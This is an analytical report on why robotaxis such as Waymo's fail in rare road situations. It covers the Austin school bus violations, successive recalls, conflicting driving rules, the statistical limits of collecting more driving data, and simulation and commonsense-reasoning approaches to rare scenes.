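The city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo on 20 November that the district's cameras had caught 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But the 12-day rollout began that day, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software.

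This explanation can't account for the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dates the latest to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Every affected car had the repair by then. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, though Education Week (2026) gives 23.

The rate may still have fallen. The eight weeks after the district's letter included only about five weeks of school because of Thanksgiving and the winter holiday. At 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected seven or eight more in that time, but it counted five. If violations occur independently at a steady rate, a count of five or fewer would occur about one time in four even if the repair had done nothing. The winter figures are therefore consistent with a repair that had no effect or one that helped moderately.

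Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny says in its blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the regulator's filing, that it could not check this claim. If the claim is right, and the district's cameras and police kept working as before, the improvement is large. Even at one violation per school week, Austin alone would have issued more than 20 citations by November. But a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, and the first event Waymo knew of, which it found through its own monitoring, did not lead to one.

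The repair may have worked better than NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after it suggests. The agency opened its inquiry almost a year after the repair and has kept the total number of incidents confidential. If its count covers three months of school before the repair and nine months after it, equal numbers in the two periods would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because the fleet doubled its weekly mileage between October 2025 and February 2026. If the count ends early in 2026, however, the same finding would suggest that the repair achieved very little.

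### Other ways to pass a bus

The recall dealt with cars that drove off because the software judged them to be in the way, but other faults can lead to the same violation. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car slowed near a school bus but did not appear to stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all.

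The incident on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A software rule to stay stopped for a bus with active signals does not help when remote assistance reports that the signals are off.

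Five weeks earlier, NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and when staff could let a car proceed. The agency also asked how many stopped buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Waymo has publicly said only that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

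The car's question suggests that it had trouble reading the bus's lights, and Waymo had already tried to gather data on school bus lights. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars to record them for four hours. Waymo described this as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Hafezizadeh said that the cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards.

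His remark is weak evidence against targeted data. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the cars' software that winter may not have used the recordings. The lack of citations since March is consistent with a later update that did use them, but Waymo has credited only unspecified "significant improvements". Four hours with parked buses would also provide few examples of rain, low sun or a bus half hidden behind a lorry.

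### Into the construction zone

Waymo's repairs for freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

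Waymo said the May events may have happened because the cars had not recognised the construction zone, or because the software had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It did not name those hazards, but they could have included a line of stopped traffic. A planner with a heavy penalty for stopping in a fast lane may steer through a gap between cones to avoid stopping. This is a good choice if the closed lane is empty, but could be fatal if people are working there.

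Waymo's first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, described the remedy in one general sentence. The amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

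About five months later, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes, and California banned its driverless freeway trips. Lanes close for other reasons too, so the two recalls may not describe the same defect, and some of the construction zone entries that California cited may date from before the June update. But Waymo had changed its cars' handling of closures twice in three months and still had to take them off freeways.

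### Seven recalls

Waymo's earlier recalls concerned obstacles. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. In May 2024, an empty car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over for a passenger, because the software rated the damage from hitting the pole as low. A third recall, in May 2025, followed at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

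| Recall | What the car perceived | Wrong decision | What Waymo changed | Has the fault returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, towed pickup | The pickup, at an odd angle | Forecast the wrong path for it | Prediction software | Not known |
| June 2024, telephone pole | The pole | Treated hitting it as minor | Software and map | Not known |
| May 2025, gates and chains | Unclear | Drove into them | Software | Not known |
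| December 2025, school buses | The bus; it stopped or slowed | Moved off to avoid being in the way | Staying still now comes first | Violations continued, at least one with another cause |
| June 2026, construction zones | Sometimes the zone, sometimes not | Drove in at speed | Recognition, priorities and speed | Probably, at least in a similar form |
| November 2026, police hand signals | The officer, then a clear junction | Moved off when the officer was out of view | Software, by 6 November | Too early to tell |
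| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Entered the lanes | Took the fleet off freeways | No software remedy when filed |

Where the table lists "Not known", the fault may still be there. A car that hits a pole leaves evidence, and companies must report many crashes, but nobody counts the times a car nearly hits one. The school bus faults look worse than the others partly because the district had cameras on every bus.

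### Rules that collide

In the school bus recall, the software prioritized making way for other vehicles over staying still. In the construction zones, it prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the zones. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian partly because its software prioritized clearing the lane over staying where it was. Each of these rules has a safety purpose in ordinary traffic.

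Conflicts of this kind are hard to list in advance. A system with 50 driving rules has 1,225 pairs of rules (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Most pairs never conflict, but engineers have to work out which ones might, and in which scenes. The school bus repair settled the conflict between one pair. A conflict among three rules might need its own decision, for example when a bus is stopped, an ambulance is behind the car and an officer is waving.

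A fixed ranking of all the rules would settle every conflict between them, but the right order depends on the scene. Putting "stay still" first everywhere would have prevented the early starts at school buses, but it would have left more cars in an ambulance's way. The better repairs work across several scenes. Slowing down in a possible construction zone reduces the danger whether the car misread a sign, lost sight of the cones or had the wrong priorities. Uber made the same kind of repair after the Tempe crash by keeping an object's tracking history.

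The school bus fault also shows that engineers can cause a conflict between two rules without changing either one. Waymo changed its prediction software, and a feature that had been harmless around stopped buses began moving cars past them. To catch this before release, a company has to test each new version on scenes that seem to have nothing to do with the change. In this case, it would have had to check that a car stayed still until the bus's signals turned off, not only that it stopped.

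### The whole fleet at once

The argument for fixing faults one at a time is that each fix can reach many cars. A traffic ticket teaches one person, whereas Waymo owns all its cars and updated more than 3,000 of them in 12 days. It can also save every scene its cars fail on and test later versions against it, so that the fix is not lost. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused the district's request to suspend service.

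Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, drew the opposite conclusion from his records. He told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one, while Waymo's cars kept receiving them. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it treats the whole Austin fleet as one driver, though the fleet meets far more school buses than any person does. A fairer test would compare violations per stopped bus before and after the repair, but the public figures don't allow that.

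A shared update can spread a fault as easily as a repair. The August release put the school bus fault into most of the fleet within weeks, so cars made the same mistake around children in both Atlanta and Austin that autumn. A human driver who misjudges a bus does not pass the error on to other drivers. Waymo can limit the damage by releasing updates gradually, as it did with the repair, but only if someone notices the problem while few cars have the new version.

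The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for several hours each morning and afternoon until it could "guarantee" that they would obey the law. No software update or human driver could meet that standard. But the demand reflects a real weakness of fixing faults after the event, because the work begins only when somebody notices the fault. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault because cars were passing buses more often. In a fleet driving four million miles a week, a fault that appears once in 20 million miles would occur about ten times a year, in different cities and perhaps in different forms, and engineers would see no rise in the figures to alert them.

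## Can more driving data, real or simulated, cover the rare situations?

A fault that appears once in 20 million miles is hard to notice and hard to rule out. The usual answer is more driving, on the theory that a fleet that covers enough miles will eventually record every kind of trouble, and its owner can train the software on the recordings. Whether this works depends on how quickly new kinds of trouble run out and whether the software learns the right lesson from each recorded scene.

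### The rule of three

Suppose an event happens with probability *p* in each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability of driving *n* miles without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After *n* miles without the event, the highest *p* still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

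In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

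Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's, at four million miles a week, would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But that is enough only if there are no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years of Waymo's driving at its current pace.

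RAND's calculation also holds only if the system and its pattern of use stay the same, as Strigini points out while defending the arithmetic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says that nobody will know the fatality record until the cars have driven about a billion miles, and his interviewer argues that constant software changes raise that figure. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list discussion, traces the argument to two papers on aerospace software published almost 25 years before RAND's.

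The same formula applies to collecting training data. A fleet has to drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. Collecting a hundred examples would take about a billion miles.

### How often is the next situation new?

The rule of three works for a situation that somebody has already named. To estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, a developer can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

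Suppose one event is hidden at random from a log of events. Its kind is missing from the rest of the log only if that kind occurred exactly once. So if the next event on the road resembles a random event from the log, the chance that it is of a new kind is about the same as the share of logged events that are the only one of their kind.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 strange events, and 400 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next event is a new kind is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. If the fleet meets 4,000 strange events next week, about 160 will be of a kind it has never recorded.

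Waymo's recalls are a small real example. Eight of them, from February 2024 to November 2026, concerned a towed pickup, a telephone pole, gates and chains, school buses, floods, construction zones, police hand signals and closed freeway lanes. If construction zones and closed lanes count as one kind, the other six kinds appear once each, and the estimated chance that the next recall concerns a new kind is 6 in 8. If the pole and the gates also count as one kind, fixed obstacles, the estimate falls to 4 in 8.

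Eight events are far too few to rely on, and repairs make repeats less likely, which biases the sample towards new faults. But with a log of any size, the estimate would depend on how the developer sorts events into kinds. A developer that files every flooded street under "flood" will find fewer new kinds than one that separates a flooded underpass from a flooded car park. A category is useful if the car should respond in the same way to every event in it.

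### How fast does the unseen share shrink?

More driving always reduces the share of events that are new, but how quickly depends on how steeply frequency drops from common situations to rare ones. Suppose the second most common strange situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and the *k*-th 1/*k*² as frequent. For the shares to add up to 1, the *k*-th must have a share of about 0.61/*k*².

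After *n* events, a fleet has probably met every kind of event whose expected count, *n* × 0.61/*k*², is at least 1. That covers the √(0.61*n*) most common kinds. With 10,000 events, the fleet has met about 78 kinds, and all the rarer kinds together make up about 0.61 ÷ 78, or 0.8%, of events. With a million events, it has met about 780 kinds, and the rest make up 0.08%. The unseen share falls as one over the square root of the number of events. If strange events come at a steady rate, cutting that share to a tenth takes a hundred times as much driving.

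Other tails give very different results. The shares below come from the exact calculation, which gives slightly lower figures than the shortcut.

| How common the kinds are | Unseen share after 10,000 events | Unseen share after 1 million events | Log needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds, all equally common | 0.005% | Practically zero | About 2,300 more events |
| Each kind half as common as the one before | 0.014% | 0.00014% | 10 times as long |
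| Proportional to 1/*k*² | 0.7% | 0.07% | 100 times as long |
| Proportional to 1/*k*^1.5 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1,000 times as long |

A growing fleet also meets more strange events each week, which offsets the smaller share. Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times its October 2026 fleet. With a 1/*k*² tail, its driving log would have to grow to 25 times its length before the number of new situations per week fell back to the old level. The company could improve steadily per mile while the public saw as many odd failures as before.

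No company publishes the number of situations it has seen exactly once, so outsiders cannot measure the tail of rare situations. The public record is evidence against a very thin tail, though. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. If there were only 1,000 equally common kinds of strange situation, and a car met one every thousand miles, the fleet would have met each kind about 200 times. Yet the recalls that followed concerned flooded roads and hand signals, which no earlier Waymo recall had involved.

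This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a recall records a failure, not the first time the cars met a situation. Waymo's cars had surely met officers directing traffic before May 2026. The tail is probably heavier than in the table's first two rows, but public data can't distinguish 1/*k*² from something worse. The estimate also assumes that events are independent and that the world stays the same, but a single storm can flood a dozen streets in an hour, and a new city can bring the fleet's first winter.

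### Heavy tails and rare lessons

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if surprises on the road follow a heavy-tailed distribution, fixing each failure found by driving may never make a car safe enough. He concludes that the car must also be able to recognise when something has surprised it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares the data problem to studying a million lottery tickets. The sample would probably contain no grand prize, although the grand prize matters more than any other result.

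He also explains why the tail might be so heavy. Many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but how they are combined changes what the car should do. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, they are waiting to cross, and the car should stop and then go on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay where it is until the sign turns to "slow".

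Combinations of scene features multiply as quickly as pairs of driving rules do. A scene described by 200 ordinary features has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million triples.

Koopman's definition of an edge case weakens his argument, however. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, but also says that any mistake a working car makes is an edge case by definition. The school bus fault would then be a gap in the data, but Waymo traced it to a change in its prediction software. A conflict between two rules can also cause a failure in a scene the fleet has recorded thousands of times.

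Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous moments among an enormous variety of possible scenes matters more than the tail's shape, which they call "not essential". Because of this rarity, neural networks struggle to learn from dangerous moments even when the data include them.

At each training step, a program calculates how the network's parameters should change for each example in a batch, then averages the results. If only one example in a million is useful for learning about danger, the average is almost entirely noise from the others. Liu and Feng prove that, under two assumptions, the variance of this average is at least a million times that of an estimate that keeps only the dangerous examples' contributions. Because variance is inversely proportional to batch size, the batch would have to be at least a million times as large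 to compensate.

This assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly, particularly early in training. Neither fits driving perfectly, because a network also learns from ordinary miles how people walk and how cars brake. The real penalty may therefore be much smaller, but there is still one. Liu and Feng put the imbalance between ordinary and dangerous examples at over a million to one in safety-critical perception, while the standard remedies usually handle less than a thousand to one.

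The problem gets worse as the software improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, since it has to compare what went wrong with what went right.

Koopman's tail and Liu and Feng's rarity are separate obstacles. A network that could not learn from a one-in-a-million example would still have that problem if the tail were thin. Learning perfectly from single examples would solve it, but the network would still have nothing to learn from a scene that no car had recorded.

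### What more data has bought so far

Engineers measure the value of data with scaling laws, curves that relate a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used in training. The largest public study for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds from five seconds of a scene.

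Baniodeh and colleagues found that their driving models' prediction error fell steadily as they increased computing power, model size and data together. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the best balance was about 2.8 times as much data and a model about 4.3 times as large. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suggest that this is partly because driving models need more data to capture less common behaviour.

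A curve with a fixed minimum error above zero fitted the results much better than one without, and the error had begun to level off towards that minimum. People's unpredictability may explain part of this remaining error, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the limited information that the models received.

That last suspicion matters for rare scenes because the models received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, the lines of the road map and the states of the traffic lights. The inputs did not include floodwater, smoke or a hose across the road, so more miles in this format could not teach a model to respond to them.

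Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether better predictions meant better driving by using the models as planners in 30-second closed-loop simulations, where the car's choices affected what happened next. Failures also fell as training grew. The researchers chose interesting and varied test scenes, which makes the result more relevant to rare situations than an average over all driving, but they published no separate figure for rare scenes. They also counted a run as a failure if the car made much less progress than the human driver had, so a planner that waited at the edge of a flood could be marked as failing.

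In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities trained a single network to turn camera images into a path, using amounts of data ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver went. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by less than 3%.

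| Further cut in average error | Extra driving needed (projected) | Total data, compared with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours | 1.5 times |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours | 4.5 times |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours | 34 times |

Naumann and colleagues warn that such projections tended to be optimistic in their tests. However, the table describes a small model, and a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. Some of the diminishing returns therefore came from the small model's limited capacity rather than the data.

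The gains were also uneven. Lane keeping made up 92% of the recordings and improved most with more data. Lane changes made up 3% and improved more slowly. With 8,192 hours of data, their error was still about 1.5 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for lane keeping, even though lane changes are far more common than long-tail situations.

In a simulated motorway test, the average distance a car drove between departures from the road levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. The model was deliberately simple, with no memory of previous moments, so the result is weak evidence about commercial cars. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to a known weakness of imitation. A network that copies good drivers sees few recordings of a car drifting out of its lane, so it learns little about how to recover.

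Waymo's planners did keep improving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this trend because they compared models with different designs, but Naumann and colleagues also varied the amount of data for a single design and still found a plateau. A better explanation may be that Waymo's planners received a list of objects and a map, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated images. Waymo also had more than 50 times as much data.

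Neither study shows whether average gains carry over to the rarest scenes, which barely affect an average. If strange scenes make up 0.03% of driving, the share kept after filtering for Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, and a model fails in half of them and in 1% of ordinary scenes, its overall failure rate is 1.015%. Eliminating every failure in strange scenes would lower that rate only to 1.0%. The model could make the same gain by improving on ordinary scenes, without getting any better at handling strange ones such as flooded roads.

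The available evidence favours changing the mixture of data over collecting more of the same. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study with 30,000 hours of driving in which raising the share of rare scenes brought significant gains. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study of robots whose performance improved almost as a power law with the variety of objects and surroundings. *DriveVLA-W0* also tries to get more out of each recording by training a driving model to predict what comes next in the scene as well as the car's own path. This gives the network much more to learn from than the few numbers that describe the path.

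### Finding the rare scenes

To change the mixture, a company has to find the rare scenes in its logs. Fleets record far more than people can watch, so software picks out candidates, such as hard braking, requests for remote assistance, and driving that a model like Waymo's Critic flags as poor.

Tesla, which has a large fleet of customers' cars, proposed a method called shadow mode. As Liu and Feng describe it, the software compares its own choice with what the human driver does and flags moments when the two differ as worth keeping. They note that the literature gives no details of how Tesla does this. The method is cheap because the drivers provide the comparison for free. But it cannot find scenes in which the software and the driver make the same mistake, and it will also flag many moments when the driver was just impatient.

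Even an accurate filter returns mostly ordinary driving. Suppose it catches 90% of strange miles and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a week of four million miles with 1,200 strange ones, it would flag 1,080 strange miles and about 40,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged miles would be useful. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of ordinary miles would raise the useful share to about 21%, but a stricter filter usually misses more strange miles. Nobody reviews what the filter leaves out, so the company doesn't learn what it missed.

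Training on a much higher share of rare scenes than the road contains can make a network overestimate how likely they are. Suppose that one street in 10,000 is closed for an emergency, but one in ten training examples shows a closed street. The odds of a closure in training are then about 1,100 times the odds on the road. If a network trained on these examples gives a street a 50% chance of being closed, the true chance may be about 0.1%. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the network's odds by 1,100, but only if they know the true frequency, and for rare events they often don't. An estimate of that frequency that is too high causes needless stops, and one that is too low causes missed closures.

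### Making the scenes instead

Simulation lets a company create a rare scene instead of waiting for one. The traditional method replays a recorded drive and alters it, for instance by adding a pedestrian. This works while the simulated car stays close to the original route. If it leaves that route, the simulator has to show things that the cameras never recorded, and the images become unrealistic.

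Waymo simulates rare situations with a world model, a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would detect next in response to what the car does. The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Because Genie 3's training videos covered far more than driving, the resulting model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded.

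Waymo's examples include a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, a lion, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, placing road users, changing the road layout, or sending the car along a different path to see what would have happened. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data. Waymo says this gives the most realistic and factual results because the scene really existed.

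Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the purpose of the simulations as training on edge cases, while Waymo's post puts more emphasis on practising for rare scenes and setting a stricter safety test. The distinction matters because a flawed scene does more damage in training, where the software learns the flaw, than in a test, where an engineer can investigate a strange result. Exotic scenes, such as those with elephants, may also matter less to Waymo than its demonstrations imply. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* suggests that the company is mainly interested in changing the weather, time of day or objects in real recordings.

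The British developer Wayve published its own world model, GAIA-1, in 2023. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it was trained on 4,700 hours of driving, and its video improved with a larger model and more computing power. Waymo argues that such models, trained only on a company's own road data, learn from limited experience. General video widens that experience, but internet clips have no lidar data or record of what the driver did, so the model has to infer both.

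Simulation helps most with the obstacle that Liu and Feng describe. If a fleet has recorded three flooded underpasses, a simulator can produce 30,000 variations, so the network no longer has to learn from three examples among millions of ordinary scenes. Simulation helps less with the obstacle Koopman describes, because somebody has to think of a scene before simulating it, as Waymo's engineers did with a lion. Random combinations of weather, objects and behaviour could reveal trouble that nobody had imagined, but most would be harmless or absurd, and sorting them brings back the filtering problem.

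### What a simulated flood can get wrong

Waymo's post gives no measurement of how closely its simulations match the physical world. To train or test a car, a simulated flood needs the right depth, sensor data and forces as well as a realistic appearance.

A simulated flood built from a terrain map has a known depth at every point, but a flood in a picture generated by a neural network may not have a consistent depth. The waterline on a parked car may not match the one on the kerb, for example. A driving system trained on such pictures could learn to ignore the clues that people use to judge depth.

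Real lidar often gets no usable return from still water, and sometimes gets a false one that appears to come from below the road. A world model that learned mostly from dry streets might generate the water's surface as a solid sheet. Software trained on such scenes would look for a surface that real lidar rarely detects, and might treat the missing returns from a real flood as a sensor fault.

The simulated car also has to float and slide sideways when a real one would. If the simulation only moves the camera forward at the speed the planner requested, the car will cross every flood safely, and the planner will learn that floods are safe to cross. A physics engine, a program that calculates forces from given depths and masses, could correct this, but engineers would have to supply the depths and currents.

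Errors in how simulated people behave are harder to spot. In a real flood, drivers stop, turn round across the centre line, follow a lorry through or get out and wade. At a fire, a crew may suddenly drag a hose into a clear lane. If simulated people keep driving and walking as usual, the car won't practise responding to these behaviours. Liu and Feng warn that such inaccuracies can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is and mislead its developers.

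*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a proper check of a simulator against real crashes. The simulator, NeuralNDE, learned how traffic behaves at one roundabout. Its simulated cars crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the types and severity of the crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020.

That check was possible because people had crashed at the roundabout often enough to give a reliable rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events by RAND's formula, and Waymo has fewer than ten known encounters with deep water. Engineers can still test the parts of a simulated flood separately, by comparing simulated lidar with recordings such as those from Brisbane, or by driving a car through a tank of known depth. Checking how drivers behave around a flooded underpass at rush hour would be much harder.

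### The case for data, and the reply

Tesla has long argued for collecting a very large number of miles. In his 2016 plan, its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected regulators worldwide to require something like six billion miles before they approved self-driving cars. Customers' cars can collect that many miles much faster than a robotaxi fleet, and in many more places. Under a 1/*k*² tail, going from 200 million miles to six billion would cut the unseen share by a factor of about 5.5.

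Based on their measurements, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo call scale "a key lever" for improving performance in prediction and in simulated driving. The best models for driving are small, so a developer can run the improved versions in the car without slowing its reactions. The researchers also found that a model can learn from observations of other road users. Ten miles of observing another vehicle were as useful as two or three miles of demonstration by Waymo's own drivers, although all the observations came from Waymo's cars.

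A better argument for more data is that what a network learns from one situation can help it in similar ones. The Good-Turing calculation counts a horse on the road as new even if the fleet has seen a thousand cows, but a network that has learned that large animals move unpredictably may handle the horse without having seen one. If so, the share of events that are new overstates the share that are dangerous. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet published a test showing how well driving networks generalise in this way as their data grow.

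The main objection to relying on more data is that a fleet can encounter a situation many times and still respond wrongly. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the December recall, although the company says they encountered thousands of buses a week. Koopman sees the Waymo case as a warning that retraining may not work. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which makes it hard for engineers to work out what data would correct a bad behavior. He admits this is speculation, and at least one of the violations followed a wrong answer from remote assistance.

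Recordings of good drivers also show what they did but not why. Suppose nine out of ten drivers in the logs cross a shallow flood and the tenth turns round because the kerb has disappeared. A network trained to copy them will learn that crossing is usual. Unless it connects the turn with the missing kerb, the tenth driver will look like someone who changed their mind about the route. More recordings would help it make that connection only if they included enough drivers who turned round.

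Driving logs also don't show how heavily to penalize a mistake. Engineers can train a planner to treat drowning as far worse than a delay, but someone has to choose the penalty for driving into deep water, because no number of safe crossings will reveal it.

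## Can AI models with general world knowledge handle rare road scenes?

Driving logs contain very few cars floating away in floods, but news reports, safety leaflets and insurance advice often describe them. Rare events make up a much larger share of written accounts than of a fleet's recordings, because local news reports unusual events such as a flooded underpass. A large AI model learns from this kind of text, and from millions of pictures, before it is trained on any driving data. A car that could draw on this knowledge might handle a flood or a fire crew at work without a driving example of each.

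In their survey, Yu and colleagues accept that large models work in a fundamentally different way from human thought, but believe the models can imitate deliberation well enough to supply the judgement that driving software lacks.

### Critics who want commonsense but doubt the models

Several critics of current AI agree that machines need such knowledge. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his coauthor Ernest Davis argue that systems that only find patterns in data lack the understanding of objects, people and causes needed in unfamiliar situations. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, longtime researchers in how computers represent knowledge, argue in *Machines Like Us* (2022) that people should not trust a machine without commonsense to act on its own, because it will eventually meet something its makers did not foresee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has written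 about streets near his home where drivers routinely have to bend the rules or negotiate with pedestrians.

Marcus and Brooks do not regard large language models as the answer. Marcus objects that the models predict words without a dependable picture of the world, and he wants to combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and logic. Brooks has said that the models produce what an answer should sound like, which may not be the right answer. Brachman and Levesque's book predates the wide use of chatbots, but they want a program to store its knowledge in a form that people can inspect and correct. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical settings, so an engineer cannot look up what it has stored about floods.

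What a car does in a flood matters more than whether its model understands floods. The case for world knowledge depends on three separate claims: the model has learned that deep water can float a car, it can recognize from the camera images that a dark patch ahead may be deep water, and the car changes its path as a result. The robotaxi that drove into a flood in San Antonio failed at the last step, since its software had already flagged the water.

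### Knowledge as logical rules

Before large language models, researchers tried writing commonsense down by hand. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) combines neural networks that detect objects with logical rules about how objects behave. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with all of them. The solver can also work backwards from an observation to an event that would explain it, which is called abduction.

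*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a later paper on the method, works through the example of a car that passes behind a bus. The program has a track for each vehicle, but in the latest image the neural network detects only a bus. The solver rejects any way of matching detections to tracks that pairs a detection with a track of a different type, then picks the most likely of the rest. This assigns the detection to the bus's track and leaves the car's track without one. The program halts the car's track, searches for an event that would explain the missing detection, and infers that the bus has hidden the car.

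The rule captures the fact that things still exist when they are out of sight, and it works for any vehicle hidden behind another. An engineer can also read each step of the inference. Something similar might have helped the Cruise robotaxi keep track of the pedestrian beside it.

The example's rule against matching a detection to a track of a different type is sensible, but it would have caused trouble in Tempe, where Uber's software kept relabelling the woman. Each time her label changed, the solver could not have matched her to her old track, and another rule would have been needed to account for a change such as vehicle to bicycle.

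Yu and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of hand-written logic. Open roads keep producing exceptions, so the rules grow more complex, and engineers have to design by hand how the neural network's output connects to the logic's symbols. Suchan and colleagues tested their method on KITTI and MOT, two public collections of recorded street scenes used to measure how well software tracks objects, so their results do not show how a car would drive with it.

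### A slow adviser and a fast driver

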